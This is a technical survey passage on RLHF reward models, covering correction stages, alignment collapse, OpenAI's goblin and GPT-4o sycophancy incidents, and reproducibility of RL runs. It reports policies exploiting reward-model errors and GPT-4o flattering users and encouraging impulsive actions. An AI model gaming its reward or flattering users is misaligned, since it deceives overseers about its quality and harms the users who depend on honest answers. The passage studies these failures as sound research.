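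Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on synthetic tasks and found that some checkpoints could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve with RL. These checkpoints never produced a complete solution during training, so they never earned a reward. A modest amount of SFT on complete solutions was enough to make RL work.

The two results are compatible because the model in the biography experiment could already answer about a quarter to a third of the combined questions before RL, so it had successes to learn from. Qu therefore recommends measuring, before RL, whether the model can perform each step and whether it ever completes the whole task within a realistic number of attempts. If the model lacks some of the steps, it needs to learn those first, but if it has the steps and can't combine them, it needs some complete examples, an easier sequence of tasks or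 intermediate rewards.

### What carries over to learned reward models

The PPO experiment in *RewardBench 2* and the experiments by Razin and colleagues used learned reward models. The RL results from Qu, Kang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues come from tasks with verifiable rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

Varied responses probably matter with a learned reward model too, since it can't separate responses that are nearly identical. In the experiment with public reward models, all four had much lower reward variance on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (0.26 to 0.34) than on the version fine-tuned on UltraFeedback (0.50 to 0.64). The 3-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern. But Razin and colleagues didn't measure how varied the responses were, so other differences between the models may have contributed.

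A policy that produces only poor responses is less of a problem when training with a reward model than with a verifier. A verifier gives every wrong answer zero, but a reward model usually gives poor responses somewhat different scores, so the policy can still learn from them if those differences are accurate.

Pass@64 is harder to transfer to RLHF because it requires a reliable way to recognize a correct answer. A developer could sample 64 responses and use the highest reward model score, but a single overrated response would make the SFT model look promising. Scoring the selected response with a separate gold reward model would be safer. Without a reliable verifier, variety is also a risk, because a policy that writes more unusual responses gives the reward model more chances to overrate one.

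## What can correction stages repair?

A correction stage can make a reward model more accurate on the responses the policy now produces, but it does much less to fix a policy that has already learned from the reward model's mistakes. Developers can correct the reward model by reweighting old comparisons, collecting new ones, or updating it during reinforcement learning (RL). When the reward is faulty, they may also have to remove it, filter the data it has affected, or go back to an earlier model.

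### How a reward model goes out of date

During RL, the policy's responses drift away from those that trained the reward model, a mismatch that statisticians call distribution shift.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed the resulting loss of accuracy in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They used RL to train a generative reward model (the policy) to write critiques of other models' answers. A second reward model scored the critiques by predicting how well they matched human ones. Its accuracy gradually fell during RL when the team froze it, but stayed high when they retrained it at every step on the policy's latest critiques.

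More labels of the same kind don't necessarily help. Suppose answers get better with length up to 200 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only fit a straight line to quality against length. If the SFT model mostly writes answers of 50 to 150 words, the best-fitting line slopes upward, however many labels the team collects. A policy trained to maximize that reward will keep writing longer answers well past 200 words.

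Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but they still can't represent human preferences exactly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that, in this case, the reward model that best fits the SFT model's responses is generally not the one that best fits the current policy's responses, even with unlimited data.

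### Reweighting the old comparisons

Their method retrains the reward model on the same preference pairs, but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is relatively likely to write. In the example above, the few old answers longer than 200 words would count most, and the line would tilt downward. The steps are:

1. Train the reward model on pairs from the SFT model in the usual way.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled responses.
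3. For each old pair, calculate how much likelier the current policy is than the SFT model to write those two responses.
4. Retrain the reward model on the old pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
5. Continue PPO with the new reward model, and repeat from step 3.

If π is the current policy and π₀ is the SFT model, the weight of a pair is

w = [π(preferred|x) / π₀(preferred|x)] × [π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)]

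If the preferred response has become three times as likely and the rejected one twice as likely, the weight is 3 × 2 = 6. The labeler's choice doesn't affect the weight, because the chance of preferring one response to the other is the same whichever policy generated them. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on new pairs from the current policy, so the method needs no new responses or labels.

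Step 5 also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of the SFT model, since the new reward model should be most accurate near the current policy. PPO's value network, which predicts the baseline, starts over because it had learned to predict the old scores.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. If 99 pairs have a weight of 1 and one pair has a weight of 100, the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over four pairs. Ackermann and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward model's excess loss that is proportional to the largest possible weight. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so if the largest possible weight is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires about 100 times as many pairs.

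The usual remedy is to flatten the weights by raising each to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, the square root, the weight of 6 becomes 2.45. The weight of 100 becomes 10, which makes the average about as noisy as an average over 60 pairs. But the reward model then again fits the old distribution more than it should.

In the language-model experiments, η was only 0.001. A response's probability is a product over all its tokens, so without flattening, the weights can be extremely large or small. At this value of η, a weight of 6 becomes 1.002, and a pair whose combined likelihood has fallen by a factor of 10^40 still has a weight of 0.91. The retraining in these experiments was therefore much closer to ordinary training than the theory suggests.

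### Does the reweighting work?

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, which consists of Reddit posts to summarize, and on a version of the AlpacaFarm chat dataset with only short answers. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled about 278,000 pairs from the SFT model. It also judged how often each final policy's response beat the dataset's reference response:

| Task and policy | SFT | DPO | RL, no correction | One correction | Two corrections |
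|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

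All models used PPO except the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which used GRPO. Two corrections beat uncorrected RL in every row, by 9 to 28 points on TL;DR and about 3 points on AlpacaFarm. Only the first row averages several runs. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to a poor PPO run that scored well below the smaller Pythia model.

Corrections also helped when the judge wasn't a reward model. When GPT-4.1 nano provided both the labels and the final verdicts, two corrections raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 57.0% to 70.4%. Further corrections helped less. In a longer run with the gold model, the win rate was 74.4% after three corrections and 74.9% after four. Two corrections added 19% to the training time, mostly for retraining the reward model.

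The weights' role in the improvement is less clear. In an ablation with Pythia 1B, PPO alone reached 59.6%. Resetting the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with two corrections reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further from the SFT model.

The other 4 points come from a single run. They could be due to the weights, or to a newly trained reward model whose accidental errors differ from those the policy had learned to exploit. Retraining with equal weights would separate the two explanations, but the reported ablations don't include this. Five settings of the weighting all beat PPO, with no clear trend in η.

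Reweighting further requires the SFT model's probability for every labeled response, so a team can't apply it directly to a public dataset that pools responses from many unknown models. It also adds no information about kinds of responses that are absent from the old pairs.

### Collecting fresh labels each round

Asking people to compare the current policy's own responses does provide that information, but it costs more. Iterated RLHF repeats the cycle of labeling, reward-model training and RL.

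Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared new responses for each of 1,000 prompts, and a 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the resulting labels. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, but some overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

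The team compared several ways to use the old labels. Training on the labels from all rounds together worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this advantage comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. Fresh responses also helped, because training on only the latest labels, or on a mixture of the same size, gave much better results than the first round. Averaging the scores of the successive reward models was no better than using the latest one, although combining models worked better when each had 160 million parameters.

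The starting policy also mattered. Restarting from the SFT model each round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite better reward models. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

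A better reward model therefore doesn't automatically repair the policy. One likely reason, suggested by Wolf and colleagues, is that long optimization lowers the policy's entropy, which leaves RL few alternatives to reinforce. Ackermann and colleagues successfully continued from the previous policy, but they used a much larger KL coefficient (0.05 compared with 0.0001), so their policies had probably strayed less before the correction.

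### Updating the reward model and policy together

Several methods update the reward model during RL without new labels. Their main difficulty is finding a training signal that doesn't come only from the reward model's existing scores.

One older method, which Ackermann and colleagues used as a baseline, samples ten responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. The resulting TL;DR policy did worse than ordinary PPO for both models tested, which suggests that common responses aren't always good. For Pythia 1B, its win rate was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

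*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the policy's average score on each prompt. Responses that score clearly above this average become positive examples, and those clearly below become negative ones. The method discards responses near the average, especially early in training. The reward model learns to widen the gap between the two groups, and the policy then trains on the updated scores.

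Starting from a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model and using responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the method raised average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Further training on old preference data reached 76.4%. Other ways of using the policy's responses were less successful:

| Source of the training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 76.0% |
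| Best-scored response against worst-scored | 76.1% |
| Group's actual average as the dividing line | 68.6% |
| Learned average, with the policy frozen | 76.5% |
| Learned average, with the policy also training | 77.3% |

The resulting policies improved too. On Arena-Hard v2, GRPO with the original reward model scored 30.2%, below the starting policy's 31.9%. Updating the policy and reward model together gave 33.5%, and training a new policy with the finished reward model gave 33.9%. The last result favors starting over, as in iterated RLHF, though the difference is small.

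This method mainly makes the reward model more consistent and confident. If the reward model overrates long answers, those answers tend to score above average, become positive examples, and then score even higher. The procedure includes no outside judgment that could reverse the error.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also give the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the internal activations the policy computes for each response. They freeze most of the reward model and train only the final scoring layer and a small module that reads these states. At each step, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt form a new preference pair.

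This raised the win rate of a policy trained with RLOO on TL;DR from 75.3% to 81.6%, and the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. The hidden states seem essential, since updating the scoring layer without them lowered the TL;DR win rate to 66.9%, and replacing them with random noise made chat results worse than with the original reward model.

The benefit may depend on the setup, though. When Wang, Wu and colleagues used the method with their Qwen3 policy, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose only from 51.7% to 52.0%. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 30.2% to 32.6%.

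The critique-writing experiment at the start of this section has a firmer basis. A person's written critique of two answers can serve as a reference for any number of later critiques of the same answers, so it remains useful as the policy changes. A language model scores how well each new critique matches the reference, and these scores are used to retrain the second reward model. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that with the whole procedure, including this comparison, each training step takes 17% to 26% longer than a step that trains on verdicts alone.

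### How repeated retraining can fail

In iterated RLHF, the policy generates the data that will train the next reward model, but standard methods optimize the policy as if the reward model were fixed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this can lead to "alignment collapse", where the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the policy's responses reinforces the same errors.

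Their analysis treats the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the new data. The gradient of the policy's long-run reward then has two parts. One is the ordinary policy gradient. The other measures how the policy's responses will change the reward model's future scores, and standard RLHF leaves it out. Including it is equivalent to optimizing

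effective reward = current score + effect of training on this response on future scores

If the reward model overrates a response and labelers judge it correctly, retraining on it will lower its score. A policy that took this into account would have less incentive to produce the response. However, the exact term also rewards responses that would push the retrained reward model toward overrating them.

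Calculating the exact term is infeasible for a large network, so Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation that considers only how training on a response changes that response's own score:

adjusted score = r − γ · g · (r − U)

Here r is the current score, U is the true quality, g measures how easily training changes the score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. If γ · g is 0.4, a response with a score of 2.0 but a true quality of 0.5 gets an adjusted score of 2.0 − 0.4 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 1.4. A response whose score and true quality are both 1.5 stays at 1.5, so the better response now ranks first.

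Because the true quality is unknown in practice, a second version estimates the error from the last two reward models. If the latest retraining lowered a response's score, this version subtracts more, on the assumption that the score is still too high.

The team tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy over 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. A Qwen model then compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat standard iterated RLHF in 63.2% of comparisons, and the version without it did so in 54.6%.

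The larger figure isn't a fair estimate of the practical benefit because it comes from a method that can consult the true preferences while choosing responses. This is an obvious advantage because the correction moves each score toward the true value. The practical version won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, which is only modest evidence of a benefit. Comparing the final policies also doesn't show that the standard one collapsed.

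The clearest collapse occurred in a small simulation, where the standard policy first approached the best action and then moved away from it. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent true quality, and larger reward models often did much better without any correction. The theory also assumes that the reward model always has a single best fit to its data, which isn't true of large neural networks.

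These results are compatible with the steady improvement that Wolf and colleagues found. Their best setup trained on the labels from every round and restarted the policy each time, which probably made it harder for one policy's tendencies to dominate the data. In the simulation, the reward model trained on only the 50 most recent examples, and the policy never restarted.

### OpenAI's goblins

A faulty reward can also affect later models through their training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but it was larger with GPT-5.4.

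An internal analysis then found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. Its prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference.

To find the rest, OpenAI compared responses from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same tasks. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it favored the responses with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of the creatures increased in responses with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

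Reusing some of the model's responses as SFT data probably made the problem worse. RL had rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded responses mentioned creatures, and such mentions had become more common. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. The investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused words, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

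GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI used four fixes, each of which affected a different part of the process:

| Fix | What it could reach | What it couldn't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | Responses to users who had chosen it | Habits already in a model's weights |
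| Removing the reward for creature words | Later RL training | Existing models and data |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | Later models that would have imitated them | Quirks that nobody had identified |
| Telling GPT-5.5 in its Codex instructions to avoid them | Responses in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | The underlying habit, which returns if a user removes the instruction |

Better preference labels might not have caught this problem early, because the pattern showed up only in counts across many responses. A single goblin joke can be charming, and a labeler who compares two responses can't see that the same joke appears in thousands of others.

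### When useful rewards combine badly

A fault can also lie in the combination of several rewards. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

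OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the user-rating reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the honest answer wins 1.5 to 1.3. If the user-rating reward counts double, the flattering answer wins 2.2 to 2.0. Neither reward model has changed, so testing each one separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

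The checks before launch also failed to detect the sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Those user tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become a reward, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

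OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 to reduce the worst effects, then began restoring the previous model the next day, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an earlier model removes a bad behavior even if nobody knows which reward caused it, but it also discards the update's improvements and doesn't fix the combination of rewards for the next training run. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed one reward at a time. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good.

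## What does it take to reproduce a reported result?

Another team can usually reproduce a reward model's benchmark score to within about a point if it uses the same checkpoint. A full RLHF run is much harder to reproduce because the team must match many choices across SFT, reward-model training and reinforcement learning, and even an identical setup can produce a noticeably different policy.

### What has to stay the same

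| Choice | Why it changes the result |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | It determines which responses the policy samples first, and the KL penalty usually measures distance from it |
| Prompts | The policy learns only from responses to these prompts, so their selection, order and truncation all matter |
| Preference labels | The reward model learns from them, including any ties, errors and stated strengths of preference |
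| Reward-model checkpoint and tokenizer | Another training run can rank the policy's responses differently, and another tokenizer splits the same text into different units |
| Score normalization | It sets how much one point counts against the KL penalty, and what a score of zero means |
| KL coefficient | It determines how far the policy moves for a given gain in score |
| End-of-text handling | It affects whether the policy learns to stop, and where the reward model reads its score |
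| Response length limit | It determines which responses count as unfinished, and how far a policy can exploit a preference for length |
| Stopping rule | True quality can peak and then fall, so the last checkpoint and the best one may differ |

These choices interact. Suppose the training code gives every unfinished response a fixed score of −1. This is a penalty if finished responses average 0, but if nobody has normalized the scores and finished responses average −3, the policy gains two points on average by never finishing.

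A reward model can match a published accuracy and still produce different scores. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on soft labels, which give a target probability such as 80% instead of naming a winner. They assigned label strengths to pairs in three ways, keeping the average strength fixed. With the Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy always stayed within 0.1 percentage points of a model trained on ordinary labels. But the average gap between the two scores in a pair shrank to 90% of the ordinary-label model's gap when each pair kept its own strength, and to 82% when the team shuffled the strengths. With smaller gaps, the same KL coefficient holds the policy closer to its starting point.

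### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarization pipeline

In 2020, OpenAI published an RLHF system that summarized Reddit posts, a forerunner of InstructGPT. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt it from scratch with OpenAI's public data and Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They documented more than 20 implementation details, including these:

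- **Stopping.** Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding for short examples too. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to end a summary. The team used separate tokens.
- **Reading the score.** The reward model learns a meaningful score only at the end-of-text token, and its outputs elsewhere are almost always negative. A summary without that token therefore has no valid score, and the team gave it −1.
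- **Length.** OpenAI's reference summaries had at most 48 tokens with the GPT-2 tokenizer but up to 53 with Pythia's, so copying the limit of 48 would have cut some off.
- **Truncating posts.** When a post was too long, the code removed its last paragraph instead of cutting it off mid-sentence.
- **Dropout.** This common technique randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It changes the token probabilities on every pass, so PPO would detect a change in the policy before any update. The team disabled it.
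- **Reward whitening.** This optional step divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. It led to shorter summaries with a lower win rate, but summaries of similar length were about equally good with and without it.

The team ran PPO with and without whitening to measure its effect. It gives reasons for most of the other details but no comparisons, so it's unclear how much each one matters alone.

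Huang and colleagues couldn't recover every detail from OpenAI's original paper. Its formula for the scoring layer's initial weights contained a typo, which they corrected using OpenAI's code. The paper also described training on a million episodes, but the dataset had only 116,722 prompts, so they had to guess that OpenAI had used each prompt about 8.6 times.

The reproduction found the same trends as the original work. Larger reward models were more accurate, at 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% for the three sizes, and larger policies wrote better summaries. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger policies also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released. The numbers aren't directly comparable with the original ones because the reproduction used different base models, a single learning rate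 for all three stages, and GPT-3.5 as the judge.

PPO training was unreliable for the smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters. The team trained each model size with four random seeds, which determine a program's random choices, such as the order of the data. Two of the four runs at the smallest size overoptimized, reaching KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Their policies ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Yet both runs scored higher on the training objective than the successful ones, so choosing the run with the highest score would have selected a failed one.

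### Variation between reward models

Reward models trained on the same data with different seeds usually have similar accuracy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5 models of three sizes, using five seeds for each size, then trained five reward models per task from each pretrained model, for a total of 25 per size and task. On the summarization and assistant tasks, the standard deviation of their accuracy was between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points.

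Two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked a different best-of-16 response more than half the time, on both tasks and at every model size. Disagreement also grew during RLHF, especially with a weak KL penalty, as the policy moved away from responses like those in the training data. Reward models that started from the same pretrained model agreed more, so changing only the fine-tuning seed underestimates how much reward models can differ.

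Two reward models can be similarly accurate and still disagree often because they can make different mistakes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that retraining one configuration changed the order of 15% to 19% of response pairs. If two models disagree on 16% of pairs and each is right on half of those, they have the same accuracy.

Reward models trained on the same data can also give the same response different scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on the same frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same data. The variance of the ten scores for a response averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, or a standard deviation of about two points. Constant offsets between the models, which would be harmless, didn't explain all of the variance.

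### Variation between RL runs

To measure the effect of the RL seed alone, a team has to keep the SFT checkpoint and the reward fixed. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to develop machine-learning models, did this with three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model. The final checkpoints, after 100 updates, had success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran their final recipe for math problems three times on an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate its eventual pass rate, and put the margin of error at ±0.02. On this evidence, a difference of 0.01 between two recipes' estimated pass rates could easily be noise.

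Both experiments used rewards that a program can compute. The failed summarization runs suggest that training with a learned reward model can be much less stable, at least for small models. But Huang and colleagues also varied the seeds for SFT and the reward model, so the RL seed may not have caused the failures.

A few successful runs don't rule out occasional collapse. If a quarter of all runs collapse, three runs will all succeed 42% of the time. An average score can also be misleading, since the mean for two good policies and two broken ones doesn't reflect how any of them performs.

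A result is also harder to reproduce when it is the best of several runs. Kang and colleagues, whose SFT experiments appear earlier, reported the best of at least four RL runs per recipe. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of four runs is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, so a team that repeated one of their recipes once should expect a somewhat lower score even if it copied everything correctly.

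### Variation in evaluation

The same policy can get a different score each time it is evaluated, because a language model usually samples its answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models on math benchmarks with 20 seeds each. Accuracy varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. It varied most on AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have only 30 and 40 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points.

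The evaluation setup also affects scores. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computer clusters changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on small tests and using the same software and hardware for every model.

Evaluating on more questions also helps make a result reproducible. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an evaluation that ranked models differently when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

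Repeatedly evaluating one checkpoint can't show how much another training run would differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and always took each model's most likely next token, which removes the randomness of sampling answers. The variation between training runs was still roughly twice the error bar that papers usually quote.

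Sharing seeds between methods can make a comparison more precise. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared two ways of merging models trained on preferences. Across three seeds, each method's score on a search benchmark varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points, but the difference between the methods had a standard deviation of 0.40. Within each seed, both methods merged the same trained components, so most of the training noise canceled. Two RL runs with the same seed would probably share less noise, because their responses diverge after the first update that differs.

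### When generation and training software disagree

Setting every random seed doesn't guarantee identical runs. Most RL systems generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. Both load the same weights, but they can assign different probabilities to the same token.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training language models, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. Different programs add in different orders, and the same program may change the order when the batch size changes.

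Policy gradient methods assume that the sampled responses come from the policy they are updating. If the token probabilities used for sampling differ from that policy's, the updates favor some tokens too much and others too little. The updated policy then generates the next responses, so small errors can accumulate.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the damage by building a generation program, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. It then compared VeXact with vLLM, a widely used generation program, on math problems:

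| Model and method | With vLLM | With VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE | Training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | Training reward reached 0.753 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | Training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, and to nearly zero after step 1,665 | Training reward stayed around 0.93 |

The GRPO result held across three seeds. The average mismatch per token was small, but for a few tokens the log probabilities differed by almost 1, so one program assigned the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. The usual KL estimates stayed close to normal while the vLLM run in the second row was already getting worse, so a developer watching only KL would have missed the problem.

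vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a GLM-5.2 run that failed much sooner, with the reward collapsing around step 20. The KL divergence between the two programs was only about 0.013, yet clipping discarded roughly 45% of tokens. A run with exactly matching probabilities remained stable. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a simple test that only rewarded short responses. Any working algorithm should learn this within a handful of steps, but a precision gap kept the run from converging.

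The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, or experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the discrepancies stayed close to zero in an ordinary model but were occasionally very large in a mixture-of-experts model.

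### Reducing the mismatch

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, recommend one remedy, which is to switch from BF16 to the more precise FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 spaces the numbers near 1 eight times as closely. With FP16, both orders of addition in the example above give the same result. FP16 covers a much smaller range of values, so training code must scale up tiny gradients to keep them from rounding to zero. The switch made training more stable across several algorithms and models. It hardly changed the test scores of a finished model, so a precision setting that seems irrelevant in evaluation can still matter in training.

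The benefit of higher numerical precision depends on the rest of the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit precision for the model's final layer in both the generation and training programs, which raised the estimated final pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of their recipe. It made little difference in the finished recipe at the same model size, but it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

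Another remedy is to correct the updates. The standard correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its training probability to its generation probability. Suppose the training program's log-odds for a token are 1 higher than the generation program's. If the training program gives the token a probability of 99%, the ratio is only 1.02, but if it gives 10%, the ratio is 2.5. As with the reweighted comparisons in the previous section, very large ratios add noise, so developers usually cap them. Yu and colleagues propose a cap that is tighter for high-probability tokens. For all three mixture-of-experts models they tested, their cap gave the best average score across five math benchmarks of the methods they compared.

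In the VeXact experiments, capping the ratios and discarding responses with a large total mismatch brought the results close to those with exact probabilities. The thresholds for these corrections affect the outcome, so a team needs to know them to repeat the run.

Removing the mismatch at its source takes more engineering. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers checked every operation that computes the probabilities to make vLLM match the training program TorchTitan exactly. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that uses a single program and one copy of the weights for both training and generation. Some responses may still come from a slightly older policy, because generation continues while training updates the weights.

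Nearly all these measurements come from tasks with verifiable rewards. The mismatch arises before anything scores the response, so RLHF with a learned reward model should have the same problem, but its size there is unknown.

### Why benchmark scores are easier to repeat

Rounding has much less effect when a reward model only scores fixed responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses with three reward models on another type of GPU, using 32-bit precision instead of BF16. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher.

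One attempt to reproduce published results on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 came within 1.0 point in all twelve comparisons, which covered seven reward models, with a median gap of 0.35 points. Both the original and repeat runs use the same checkpoint to score the same responses, and an error on one response can't affect the next.

The main exception was ArmoRM, which predicts several attributes and combines them into one score. The reproduced score was within 1.2 points of the reported one on RewardBench but 4.8 points too low on RewardBench 2. The cause was not identified. When a reward model has several outputs, teams can more easily compute different scores from the same checkpoint, so a report should specify which output was used.

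These checks show that a published checkpoint has roughly its reported accuracy. Repeating the training that produced it and repeating the RL run that used it are separate tests. RL runs can collapse under one seed or software setup and succeed under another, so it is unrealistic to expect a new run to match the original within one point. It is more useful to check whether the original result lies within the range of several new runs.

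### What open releases make possible

Huang and colleagues released their code, training logs and checkpoints from each stage for all four seeds, including the failed runs. Another team can therefore start at any stage and replace one component while keeping the others fixed, or study a failure without reproducing it.

Released weights are useful even without the training data. Hochlehnert and colleagues used them to test recent math models under the same conditions. For several 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with RL, the reported improvements on AIME'24 were no larger than the variation in the starting model's score across random seeds.

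If a company releases a reward model but keeps its human preference data private, outsiders can rerun the RL stage but can't retrain the reward model with new seeds to see whether the result depended on one lucky checkpoint. They also can't check the data for labeling errors or overlap with the test prompts. Collecting new labels is a different experiment, since new annotators may have different preferences.

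Public data need documentation. OpenAI's summarization labels come in numbered batches with little explanation. A 1-billion-parameter reward model ranked 50.8% of pairs correctly in one batch and 77.1% in another, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on which batches the test includes.

### A checklist for a repeatable report

A report that another team can repeat should include:

- **Models:** the SFT, reward-model and final policy checkpoints, with their tokenizers.
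- **Data:** the exact prompts and preference labels, how the team split and truncated them, and how it handled ties.
- **Scores:** which reward-model output the team used, where in the response it read the score, and how it normalized the result.
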